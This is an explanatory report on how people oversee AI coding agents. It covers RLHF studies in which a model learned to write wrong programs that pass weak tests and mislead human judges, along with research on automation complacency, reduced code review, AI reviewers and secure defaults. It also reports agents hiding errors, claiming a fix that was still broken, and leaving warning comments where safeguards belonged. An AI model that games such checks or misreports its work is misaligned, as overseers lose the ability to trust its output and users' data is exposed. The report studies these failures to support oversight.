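Human misjudgements can also shape the models, as Parris suggested when explaining why agents hide errors. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method, makes a model more likely to give answers that people rate highly.

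In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used difficult programming puzzles to test whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) teaches models to mislead the people who judge them. They had too few human ratings of programs to train on, so they designed a reward to imitate human approval. People judging a program in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for it, so the researchers trained a small coding model by rewarding programs that passed the two easiest tests for each puzzle. The correlation between this reward and human verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation of 0.63 between different people's verdicts.

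Ten students who knew Python then judged programs that the model had written before and after this training. They covered 250 puzzles and didn't know which version of the model had written each program. They had ten minutes per program, could write and run their own tests, and earned more for correct verdicts. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its puzzle, 34 on average.

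| Outcome | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students' verdicts that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Wrong programs that students accepted | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The students approved 14.3 percentage points more of the model's programs after it was trained, but the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. Of every 100 wrong programs, the students would have accepted about 30 before the training and 48 after it. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so the increase wasn't due to less effort.

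Wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first test a student wrote. After training, the model produced wrong programs that passed all of the student's three to five tests. These programs were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer small, named functions, so students relied more on the tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the student's tests but only 26.8% of the puzzle's full set, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but not all of the student's tests.

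Like the rounds of repair on the booking site, the training removed the faults that the check could detect and left the others. When Wen and colleagues used a better check, rewarding programs for passing the full set of tests, the programs were more often correct, and the wrong ones misled people far less. If a company trained an agent on whether non-expert users kept its work, that check would probably be weaker than the students' tests.

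Wen and colleagues found a similar effect when people judged answers to questions about long stories, but that part of the study has serious problems. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that the training code cut the stories so short that the model lacked the information it needed in 86–88% of cases. The program that scored the answers was not given the stories, so it could reward an answer for being persuasive but not for being true.

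When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems and used a newer model, training raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 72%, and it no longer got higher scores for worse answers. The newer model still didn't show the original pattern when they put the shortened stories back, so the shortening can't be the whole explanation. They didn't repeat the part of the study with human judges.

The programming result has held up better. The same code cut short about a third of the puzzles and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable ones. But the critics wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming effect. Their comment appears in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique that includes the original team's reply. The team said that such cuts are common in training, and that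 hiding the story imitated human raters who have no time to read it.

The question-answering result now deserves little weight. The programming result is still reasonable evidence that training against a weak check makes wrong work harder to spot. But it comes from ten students and one small model, and nobody seems to have published a replication with human judges.

### Noticing, understanding and confidence

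An overseer can fail to notice a fault, notice it without understanding it, or feel sure without good reason that the work is sound. Explanations help with some of these failures more than others.

Suppose the owner of the physiotherapy practice hasn't noticed that patients can open each other's appointments. An explanation that says "patients log in to see their appointments" would not help her, but "any logged-in patient can open any appointment by entering its number" probably would, because it states the lack of a safeguard as a fact, and Virk and Liu's participants were better at objecting to stated facts. However, an agent that left out the permission check may also leave it out of the explanation, although some interfaces prompt users about such things.

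Explanations are most useful when the owner has noticed something but doesn't understand it. If a scanner reports an "insecure direct object reference", translating it as "one patient can read another's appointment" lets her see why it matters. She still can't tell whether the warning is correct or whether the agent's repair works.

Using an agent doesn't seem to help people understand their code. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports an experiment in which coding agents helped people complete an initial task but left them with a poorer understanding of their code. The participants were no better at extending the code afterwards, but they preferred working with the agents.

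In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people do Python tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a fault the available checks didn't catch. Participants often missed these faults while feeling highly confident, though they readily caught faults that caused a visible failure. When they missed a fault, some had made only generic checks or never produced evidence of it, and others had seen the evidence but misread it. Since these people were doing programming tasks, overconfidence is evidently not limited to those who can't program.

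Explanations can make overconfidence worse. Virk and Liu cite earlier research in which explanations led people to rely more on an AI's recommendations, even when the explanations were wrong. General warnings don't solve the problem either, because they don't identify which parts of a program to check. The marketing staff saw a warning on every task and still missed serious flaws, and the non-developers whom Fawzy and colleagues surveyed already believed that AI-written code is often faulty.

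A more useful explanation would tell the owner how to make the software fail visibly, for example by trying one patient's appointment link from another patient's account. She would then know something was wrong without understanding the code.

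## Why people who can read code stop reading it

A programmer who read the code of the physiotherapist's booking site could see that it doesn't check whether an appointment belongs to the patient requesting it. But many people who can judge an agent's code now accept much of it unread.

In 2025, Simon Willison insisted on a firm distinction between vibe coding and professional work. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, Willison (2026) admitted that he no longer reviewed every line his agents wrote, even in software that other people would depend on. The unreviewed parts are vibe-coded by his own earlier definition.

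His reason was that the agents had become reliable. He is sure Claude Code can correctly write a function that queries a database and returns the results. He still felt guilty about using code he hadn't reviewed, but defended the habit by comparing the agent to another engineering team. When he managed engineers, his team used services that other teams had built, such as one for resizing images, and looked at the code only if something went wrong. He concedes that, unlike Claude Code, a human team has a reputation to protect and can answer for its mistakes. The comparison is also weak because somebody on the other team had presumably read the image service's code, while possibly nobody has read the agent's.

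His example of a safe task also resembles the one that goes wrong on the booking site, where the appointment page reliably returns the right record but gives it to anyone who requests it.

Willison sees a risk of "normalization of deviance", a term the sociologist Diane Vaughan coined in her study of the Challenger disaster. People break a safety rule, nothing bad happens, and breaking it becomes normal. Each time an agent writes good code without his supervision, he becomes more likely to trust it at the wrong moment.

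### How reliability erodes checking

Suppose a programmer spends ten minutes reading each change an agent makes and catches every serious fault. If one change in ten has such a fault, she finds one every 100 minutes of reading, on average. If the agent improves until only one change in 500 has a fault, she finds one every 83 hours.

Whether she should stop depends on what a fault would cost, because a more reliable agent makes faults rarer but doesn't reduce the cost of each one. Ten minutes of her time costs, say, £10. If a fault would cost £1,000, reading a change saves £100 on average at the higher fault rate but only £2 at the lower one, so she should stop. If a fault would expose patients' records and cost £100,000, reading still saves an average of £200 per change at the lower rate, so she should carry on.

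In practice, she doesn't know the fault rate and has to estimate it from experience. If she starts with no idea what the rate is, and then sees n changes without a fault, a standard estimate of the chance that the next one is faulty is

1 / (n + 2)

This gives about 8% after ten sound changes and 0.2% after 500. The estimate is reasonable if she would have noticed any faults. But if she has only been running the program, missing permission checks don't raise her estimate, and 500 uneventful approvals are almost no evidence of how often the agent leaves one out. By not reading, she also loses the evidence that could have shown her that stopping was a mistake.

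Psychologists studied this problem in factories and cockpits long before coding agents existed. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that engineers automate a process because they think people are unreliable, then ask a person to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. She cited research suggesting that even a motivated person can't attend properly to a display for more than about half an hour if hardly anything happens on it. Operators also lose skill from lack of practice, even though the situations that require them to take over tend to be difficult.

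Later experiments measured this loss of attention, which researchers call automation complacency. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers run a flight simulation in which an automatic system monitored the gauges and sometimes missed a problem. Volunteers who had other tasks to do at the same time overlooked many more of these failures when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing. Those who only had to watch the gauges caught the failures well. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and that practice alone doesn't eliminate it.

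The half-hour limit matters little for code, because a gauge has to be watched continuously but a programmer can review a finished change whenever they have time. Competition from other tasks matters more, because the main attraction of an agent is that the programmer can do something else while it works.

### What approval records show

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked the user's permission by default before running a command or changing a file, but users could turn on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions.

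Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent after a request. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving each step and instead intervene when something needs correcting.

That is plausible, but interruptions are only a rough sign of vigilance. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some happened because people already had what they needed. The experienced group is also unusual. The data covers accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day. People who trusted the agent less may have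 stopped using it long before reaching 750 sessions.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports more direct evidence from an experiment. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do a coding task, and at one point in each session replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

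Anthropic published this to promote an automatic replacement for human approval, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. The testers also worked in an artificial environment and might have been more careful if their own files had been at risk. Even so, the complacency research would predict the decline over a session, and the low starting point suggests that many people were hardly reading the requests from the beginning.

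In ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission requests. This alone is weak evidence that they aren't reading them, because most requests are harmless and a careful reader would approve those too. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval. Plans come up less often than commands and concern what the user wants, so they probably get more thought. Some users, though, will reject a plan because they changed their minds, not because they found a fault.

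None of these figures measures how much code people read. A person can approve each command by hand without ever opening a file, or let the agent run every command without approval and still read the finished code line by line.

### What developers check instead

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) uses interviews to examine what experienced developers do. The 17 interviewees all used coding agents at work, most of them daily, and twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

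The developers did much of their oversight before the agent wrote anything. They gave it standing instructions, listed things it must never delete, agreed a plan with it and divided the work into small tasks. They rarely watched it work. Afterwards they reviewed the result, which they found hard because they hadn't written the code. One developer needed a long time to understand the code for a change as small as a font size. Whenever they asked for a correction, the agent might also change something else, so they felt they had to review everything again.

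Many had therefore found quicker ways to check the agent's work. Some developers read the agent's plan and assumed that the code followed it. This would not have helped with the booking site, where the faulty code would still match a plan such as "patients can view their appointments". Others relied on passing tests. One developer argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, nobody would need to look at the code. Developers also skimmed the agent's summaries, or looked only at the names and inputs of functions.

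The developers were most trusting in areas they didn't know. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. This developer said they had reviewed every line and that it all "looked legit". Reading the code wasn't much of a safeguard in this case, because an expert in one language had become a non-expert overseer in another. Agents make it easy to take on such work, so people who use them may more often be unable to judge the result.

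Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. Some developers adjusted their effort to the stakes. The developer who let agents "run wild" did so on prototypes. Another approved every line of serious work, partly because colleagues in meetings would rely on them to know exactly how the code behaved. The interviews were in July and August 2025, when agents made more mistakes than they do now, so developers may well read less today.

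Worrying about AI-written code doesn't seem to make developers want to check it more often. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 21 users of coding agents, nearly all with at least eight years' programming experience. Thirteen were concerned about subtle bugs that get through review, and 12 about losing their understanding of the code. Yet 11 wanted the agent to check in with them only at important milestones, and two more only when something risky or unexpected came up.

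### How much code agents now write alone

*SWE-chat* is the best public data on how coding is shifting to agents. It collects sessions from programmers who install a tool called Entire, which records their conversations with coding agents and tracks who wrote each line of code. By September 2026 it held almost 18,000 sessions from 707 public projects.

In 41.1% of the sessions, the agent wrote at least 99% of the code that the programmer kept. In another 33.9%, the human and the agent both contributed, and in the other 25.0% the human wrote everything and used the agent for other things, such as explaining code. The share of sessions in the first group grew from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. Part of that growth may come from a change in who was contributing, since the number of projects more than tripled between April and September. The programmers are also early adopters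 who work in public, and about 16% of the sessions come from the project that develops Entire.

*SWE-chat* calls the first group "vibe coding" based on who wrote the code, regardless of who read it. The most common type of user in the vibe-coded sessions, at 36.7%, was the "expert nitpicker", who has a stable goal and keeps correcting how the agent carries it out. Users objected to the agent's work after about 46% of prompts, whether or not the agent was writing all the code. An AI model labeled the user types and objections, so the percentages are approximate.

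Correcting the agent closely doesn't prove that people were reading the code, either. In one published example, the agent reported that it had fixed a feature, and the user replied with a screenshot showing that it was still broken. The owner of the physiotherapy practice could have done that. People kept 65.0% of the agent's lines when it wrote all the code, compared with 55.9% when they shared the work. They may have kept more because the code was better or because they looked at it less carefully.

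An automatic scanner flagged 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 added lines in vibe-coded commits, 0.15 in shared commits and 0.12 in commits humans wrote alone. The vibe-coded rate is about 3.8 times the human-only rate. The low rate for shared commits suggests that an agent's involvement isn't enough to make code insecure, and that human participation may keep some flaws out. But people chose when to take part and may have left different kinds of work to the agent, which could explain some of the difference.

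The line counts are odd too. The rate for all commits together was 0.13, so close to the human rate that vibe-coded commits can have supplied at most about 5% of the lines. The other commits must have been far larger. If some of them consisted mainly of imported or machine-generated files, which add many lines but few flagged flaws, human code would look safer than it is. The scanner's warnings are also unconfirmed. The ratio of 3.8 is a reason for concern about code that agents write alone, but it's a poor estimate of the harm done by not reading it.

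### Losing track of the code

People who stop reading code may later find it hard to start again. In an experiment in *(Im)Paired Programming*, 54 computer science students built a web version of a game similar to noughts and crosses. Half used an agent that edited their files directly. The others used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only general examples of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

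The students then answered 12 questions about their own programs without looking at the code, apart from any snippets in the questions. The questions covered which functions the program contained and what would happen if a given piece changed. Students who had used the agent scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower, which researchers conventionally count as a large difference.

Students who had done better on a web programming test built better games with the chatbot, but nearly everyone who used the agent built a good game, whatever their skill. In both groups, more skilled students still tended to understand the code better. A teacher or employer who judged the agent's users by their games would therefore have had little idea which of them could explain how the games worked.

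Those who automatically accepted the agent's edits answered 62% of the questions correctly, compared with 78% for those who approved each file separately. These groups had only six and seven people, and the second had also done better on the skill test, so approving files one at a time may not have caused the difference. Even the second group scored below the average for students who used the chatbot. People may learn less about a program by reading an agent's edits than by writing the program themselves.

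Several students said they saw no need to review the changes because they could preview the website. One rarely reviewed anything despite expecting this to be "detrimental in the long run". The students had no particular reason to understand their code, since they didn't know they would be asked questions later. Professionals who have to maintain a program for years might make more effort.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, Anthropic, 2026) examined how AI assistance affects learning a skill that carries over from one program to the next, rather than understanding a single program. In the study, 52 programmers, mostly junior, completed tasks with a Python library that was new to them, and half of them had an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the group without it averaged 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors.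 The assisted group was not significantly faster at the tasks. Within that group, people who asked the AI to explain things tended to score higher than people who left the work to it.

Both experiments lasted no more than a few hours, so they can't show whether experienced programmers lose skills they already have. But they do support part of Bainbridge's argument. An overseer has to know the code to notice that something is wrong with it, and people used to gain much of that knowledge by writing it. If they neither write nor read the code, they will take longer to inspect it closely later and will find fewer problems.

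### Twice the output and no more reversals

The best evidence that reading less can be harmless comes from a software company whose technology chief told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting) per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

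Human review didn't keep up with the number of pull requests, which grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Because there were also more pull requests, the number with no human review rose about ninefold. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%.

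The company does not seem to have suffered for this, though one might expect it to have if human review had been preventing a lot of damage. Programmers can undo a bad change by reverting it, and the share of pull requests that did so fell slightly. In the week or two after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature in the same project.

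This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It also supports Willison's view that agents can do a lot of routine work without supervision, at least in a company with experienced engineers and automated review. The old reviews may not have been very thorough either. Before the change, human reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without a written comment, and that share stayed about the same afterward. Those reviewers may have read every line, but the records can't show whether they did.

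People revert a change only when a fault shows, somebody traces it to that change, and undoing the change is easier than repairing the fault. A broken payment page often meets these conditions within hours, but a missing permission check may not show for years.

Suppose that out of every 1,000 changes, 20 visibly break something and are reverted, and another 10 contain a hidden security flaw. One in 50 of these flaws is found in time to revert the change, so the expected number of reversions is 20.2. If the number of hidden flaws triples to 30, the expected number of reversions rises to 20.6. The reversion rate goes from 2.02% to 2.06%, an increase too small for anyone to notice.

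Counting reversions also misses faults that developers repair with a new change. By April 2026, bug-fix pull requests per developer had grown 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes were for old bugs or for new ones that the AI had introduced. A company with new capacity might well use it to clear a backlog of old bugs. The check on follow-up fixes supports that explanation, but it was coarse because it didn't show whether a fix touched the same files as the earlier change.

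Less review could lower the reversion rate simply because fewer people look at the code and notice that something should be undone. He and his colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems. To find out how many hidden flaws got through, security experts would have to compare a random sample of code changes that no human had reviewed with a sample from before human review was reduced.

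## What can take the place of reading the code

At the software company that He and colleagues studied, AI systems took over much of the reviewing that people stopped doing. The owner of the physiotherapy practice could use an AI reviewer too. She could also word her requests more carefully, use a tool that prompts her to specify what she wants, or rely on safeguards in the platform that hosts her site. She could do any of these without understanding code, though in each case she would have to trust something she can't fully check.

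### Better instructions

Changing the request takes almost no effort and can make a large difference. Deng and colleagues tested this on 70 of the 1,186 flaws that agents had introduced into the live applications the team audited. They took each project back to a state without the flaw, asked an agent for the same feature again, and checked by hand whether the same or a similar flaw had returned.

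The baseline used GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-range OpenAI model, and a short request like one a non-expert might write. Seven other set-ups each changed one thing from the baseline. Deng and colleagues ran every set-up three times on every flaw, for 210 runs per set-up and 1,680 in total.

| Set-up | Runs in which the flaw returned | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 54 | 25.7% |
| Request asks for code "ready for production" | 23 | 11.0% |
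| Agent loads a ready-made set of security instructions | 25 | 11.9% |
| Request asks for well-structured code | 48 | 22.9% |
| Request asks the agent to review its changes | 50 | 23.8% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 55 | 26.2% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 83 | 39.5% |
| Request gives detailed technical instructions | 96 | 45.7% |

Asking for production-ready code more than halved the failures, and the owner could do that without knowing anything about security. Asking the agent to check its own work led to only four fewer failures in 210 runs, a difference that could easily be chance. The strongest model did no better than the middle one, although both did much better than the weakest.

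Detailed technical instructions made the results much worse. Judging by the records of these runs, the agent seems to have followed the details literally and relied less on its own judgement about security. A beginner could cause the same problem by asking a chatbot to make her request sound more professional. Deng and colleagues advise users not to supply technical details they don't fully understand.

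The "ready for production" request helped most with flaws caused by missing safeguards that nobody had asked for. These flaws appeared in 6% of runs instead of 24%. The request helped less with flaws caused by making an error message go away, which appeared in seven of 27 runs, compared with 13 in the baseline. This smaller improvement matters for vibe coding because so many requests are for repairs.

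In 90 of the 434 failures, the agent had noted the risk and still produced insecure code. It often left a warning, a comment or a recommendation where the safeguard should have been. A programmer who read it could act on it, but an owner who never opens the files won't see it. Three identical attempts gave differing results for 22% of the combinations of flaw and set-up, so one good result is weak evidence that the next will be good.

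Every flaw in this experiment came from a place where an agent had already made a mistake, so 25.7% is not the failure rate for ordinary features. Deng and colleagues also checked only for the original flaw. A "production" request may produce longer code, which could contain other flaws.

In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) tested whole applications. He wrote 100 specifications for web applications and had two agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, each build every application twice, once with a paragraph of security requirements in the request and once without. The requirements included strong protection for stored passwords and a rule that users may act only on their own resources. Andročec then ran the same scanners on all 400 applications.

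With the paragraph, the average number of findings per application fell from 20.1 to 13.5. After statistical adjustment, the drop was 35%, and the effect was about the same for both agents. High-severity findings in the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54.

But adding the security paragraph to the request also roughly doubled the number of outside software packages the applications used, from about three each to more than six. High-severity warnings about known flaws in those packages rose from 198 to 344, raising total high-severity findings from 301 to 398. The packages were no worse on average, but there were more of them, and some served no purpose. One specification was only for a page that greets visitors by name, yet the security paragraph still included an instruction to protect passwords. Among Node.js applications that didn't need user accounts, 95% came with a login or session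 package when the request included the paragraph, compared with 45% when it didn't.

Three packages accounted for all the warnings that came only from newly added packages. None of the twelve applications that used alternatives to them had a high-severity package warning. An experienced developer could ask for the better packages by name, but the owner wouldn't know she had a choice.

Most of the improvement was in faults that scanners find easily, such as missing security headers (settings that tell a visitor's browser to take precautions). Scanners are poor at finding the booking site's missing permission check, so a 35% drop in their findings is weak evidence of whether patients can read each other's records. The replay is better evidence of this because people judged each result. Andročec expects security instructions to help most when the agent is choosing the defaults for a new application.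 That would fit the SusVibes result, where agents changing existing projects barely improved even when they were told which flaw to avoid.

### A second AI as reviewer

Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub all offer agents that look for vulnerabilities in a code change before a project accepts it. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how many vulnerabilities such reviews catch. Its benchmark, SecPRBench, consists of 265 real changes that introduced a vulnerability into large projects such as Firefox. Each reviewer got the change, its description and the project's code, but no hint about the vulnerability. A report counted as a catch only if it explained the vulnerability's actual cause.

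The eight models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. Grok 4.6 scored highest, but its lead over GPT-6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 was not statistically significant. Opus 5.5 averaged 1.4 minutes and $0.44 per change, which even a small practice could afford. AI reviewers are also improving quickly. GPT-6 Sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, and missed only four that the older model had found.

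Results for ordinary bugs are similar. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 code changes containing bugs that people later found and fixed. Claude Opus 5 identified 71.9% of these bugs in its top five comments, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier.

The same study estimates that human and AI reviewers together would catch 82.1%. This figure depends heavily on how the benchmark was built. Half of the bugs were ones that human reviewers had caught before the project accepted the change, and half were ones they had missed, so the human score was fixed at 50%. Opus 5 caught 64.2% of the bugs that people had missed, which gives

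0.5 + 0.5 × 0.642 = 0.821

The owner can't add a human reviewer's half of the total. Her own contribution would be whatever she noticed on the screen.

AI reviewers scored up to 25.5% lower on private code from a large company, where more of the bugs depended on project knowledge that wasn't visible in the change. The booking site has a small version of this problem, because only the owner knows whether a parent may open a child's appointment. The reviewers were also less likely to catch a bug in a change meant to fix another bug. The researchers suggest that checking the fix distracts them from new bugs it may introduce.

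#### False alarms and wrong explanations

Neither benchmark measures false alarms, because a comment that doesn't match the known flaw may still describe a real one. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) tries to account for false alarms by scoring reviewers on the share of their comments that somebody could act on, as well as on the known defects they find. For vibe-coded applications, the best indication of how common false alarms are comes from the audit of live sites, where 44% of the distinct flaws that AI auditors reported failed later checks.

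SecPRBench shows that the owner could learn little by counting warnings. The reviewers also examined each change with its known flaw repaired. The four leading models reported only 4% to 14% fewer problems in the repaired versions. Some of the remaining reports may have been correct, but someone who can't judge them would see a list of almost the same length before and after a serious vulnerability was fixed.

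In 68% of the misses, the reviewing model reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but misidentified what was wrong. For example, one change to curl, a program for transferring data, left it pointing to memory it had already released. Four models reported that curl never released the memory. A coding agent that acted on this report might leave the real fault in place or make it worse, and the owner would see only that the agent had dealt with the warning.

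#### When reviewers miss the same flaws

Using several reviewers seems like an obvious remedy. If two reviewers each miss 20% of flaws and their mistakes are independent, they both miss

0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04

or 4%. If they miss exactly the same flaws, the second reviewer adds nothing and the pair still misses 20%.

The truth is usually somewhere in between, because some flaws are harder than others. Imagine that 10% of flaws are so obscure that neither reviewer ever finds them, and that each reviewer misses one in nine of the rest, independently. Each still misses 20% overall, but together they miss

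0.10 + 0.90 × (1/9)² ≈ 0.11

or 11%, nearly three times the figure for full independence.

The SecPRBench results are much further from independence. If the four leading models missed flaws independently, their miss rates imply that all four would miss about one of the 265 flaws. In fact, all four missed 24. The other four models found only one of those, leaving 23 that none of the eight found. Buying a third or fourth opinion would therefore help the owner much less than the models' individual scores would imply.

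The agent that wrote the code may share the reviewer's blind spots too, which could be one reason asking it to check its own work helped so little in the replay experiment. But AI systems can find flaws in AI-written code when they have specific instructions. In the audit of live applications, Claude Code was told in detail what to look for, and it found vulnerabilities in projects that Claude Code had built. A general request to "review your changes" gives an agent much less guidance.

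Specialised tools don't always help, though, and the owner could not have guessed from the product descriptions which ones would. OpenAI's Codex Security found 8.3 percentage points fewer of the SecPRBench flaws than the same model without it, mostly because it more often reported nothing. Anthropic's Defending Code system raised Opus 5.5's score by 7.7 points, at about ten times the cost.

SecPRBench covers code in C, C++ and Rust, so its exact figures don't apply to a booking site. The models it tested found nearly three quarters of memory flaws but only about half of logic errors. A missing permission check is closer to a logic error, so the rate for logic errors may be the better estimate of how often a model would catch one.

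### Questions the user can answer

The agent had to guess who may see an appointment on the booking site because nobody asked the owner. A tool could ask her whether the patient who booked it, every member of staff, or a parent who booked for a child should be able to see it. She can answer without understanding code, and her answer gives the agent a written requirement that it can test.

Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, built a system that asks users about their requirements before a coding agent writes the software. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI on work they cannot judge unaided. The system divides a short request into a tree of topics, such as core functions and business rules. On each topic, it asks the user to choose between options or rank them, and the user can also reply that they don't know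 or don't care. It uses each answer to adjust the remaining questions, then writes a requirements document for the coding agent.

To test it, Zhou and colleagues used AI models to write requirements documents for 37 real websites and treated each document as what the user wanted. They gave another AI model the full requirements and instructed it to play a non-expert user. An AI judge then measured how many of the original requirements appeared in the new document.

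| Model that wrote the document | Coding agent, no questions | Free-form chat | Structured questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% |

Zhou and colleagues highlight that structured questions improved Gemini's score by 54% relative to free-form chat. Free-form chat was a weak comparison for Gemini, because its coding agent scored higher without asking anything. Compared with asking nothing, structured questions improved Gemini's score by 19% and Claude's by under 4%.

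The design follows sandwiching, a type of experiment in which non-experts supervise an AI that knows more than they do and experts grade the outcome. Here, AI models stood in for most of the people. The simulated users chose the same answers as human annotators 68% of the time, nearly as often as the annotators agreed with each other (72%). But the annotators had also seen the full requirements, while the owner has no such document and may never have considered some of the things the system asks about.

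The study included only one real non-expert, who took part in ten cases. The documents matched the requirements better as this person answered more questions, but the study didn't compare the method with another. In one published exchange, about a tool for monitoring a website's speed, the person chose the recommended option for two of three questions. Accepting a recommendation is a reasonable way to handle a technical choice, but it leaves the decision to the model.

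Zhou and colleagues also trained a model to ask better questions, at first by penalising it whenever the simulated user answered "don't care". The average score rose slightly, from 52.7% to 53.6%, but the score for non-functional requirements, the section that would normally cover security, fell from 53.9% to 52.2%. Such small changes may be noise, and the training didn't cover non-functional requirements. But if an owner answers "don't care" to a question about access rules, the penalty teaches the model to ask fewer such questions, even though the site needs an answer.

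The system improved finished websites as well as documents. When a coding agent built sites from the documents, an AI judge found that the sites met 65.6% of the requirements, compared with 33.8% for sites built without the questions. None of these tests measured security, and Zhou and colleagues say the system isn't meant for safety-critical work.

#### A map of the program

Another approach shows people how a program works without making them read the code. Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe-GUIDE*, built an interface that displays a project as a map of its functions, with arrows for the connections between them. The map updates as the agent works and highlights the parts it has changed. An AI model draws the map and writes its descriptions, so the user has to trust that they match the code.

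Sixteen developers used a coding agent to complete three tasks, half with the map and half with only the chat. All passed the tests for every task. They then answered questions about the features they had asked the agent to build, with the project still open. The median score was 6.0 out of 16 with the map and 5.5 without it, a negligible difference. People with the map seemed to learn more about how parts of the program fit together and less about where to find particular code. They also kept up their speed on later tasks, while the others slowed down. With only eight people in each group, both patterns are only suggestive.

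All eight people with the map admitted accepting at least some changes without really checking them. They mostly used the map to find their way around, and relied on tests or the code itself to check the changes. One wanted to write tests that the agent couldn't see.

The participants were programmers, so the study can't show whether the map would help the owner. It would probably help her ask better questions by showing her that "patient accounts" and "appointments" are separate parts of the site. But the map may not show her what the program lacks, because an arrow between the two parts would look the same whether or not the code checks whose appointment it is.

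### Secure defaults and checks before publication

Instructions, reviewers and questions all depend on an AI model doing the right thing. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 142 studies and found that most proposed defences rely on a model's judgement. A platform can instead set fixed limits that apply whatever the model decides.

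Database rules are a good example. In PostgreSQL, the database system that Supabase uses, this line switches on row-level security for the appointments table:

```sql
alter table appointments enable row level security;
```

If nobody has written rules for the table, ordinary visitors get no rows by default. If an agent omits the rules, the appointments page will be empty, and the owner will immediately notice a defect that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

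Code on a server can bypass this protection with a special key. And when the owner complains about the empty page, the agent can fix it by adding a rule that lets everyone read everything. A platform that switches on row-level security therefore also needs to check what the rules allow, which Lovable's first security scan didn't do.

A platform could run a stronger check before each publication by creating two imaginary patients and trying to open one patient's appointment from the other's account:

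```python
def test_appointments_are_private():
    anna, ben = new_patient(), new_patient()
    number = anna.book("Monday 9:00")
    assert anna.open(f"/appointments/{number}").status == 200
    assert ben.open(f"/appointments/{number}").status == 404
```

The first assertion requires Anna to see her own appointment, and the second requires the site to refuse Ben. Both are necessary, because a site that refused everyone would pass the second. The original booking site would fail, and the platform could block publication until the agent fixed it.

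The platform can't write this test unless someone specifies that appointments are private, since other data, such as a shop's product pages, should be visible to everyone. The owner can do that. She would still have to trust that the test covers every route to the data, including the ones she never sees, but she wouldn't have to interpret a security warning.

Deng and colleagues similarly recommend that agent developers turn common unstated requirements into rules that software can check, and that unresolved risks stop the work instead of only being noted in a comment. They also want automatic checks for exposed secrets and default passwords before an application goes live. However, a check with too many false alarms can block sound applications and lead people to look for a way around it. Blocking makes most sense for faults that a test can demonstrate, such as a login that accepts the wrong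 password.

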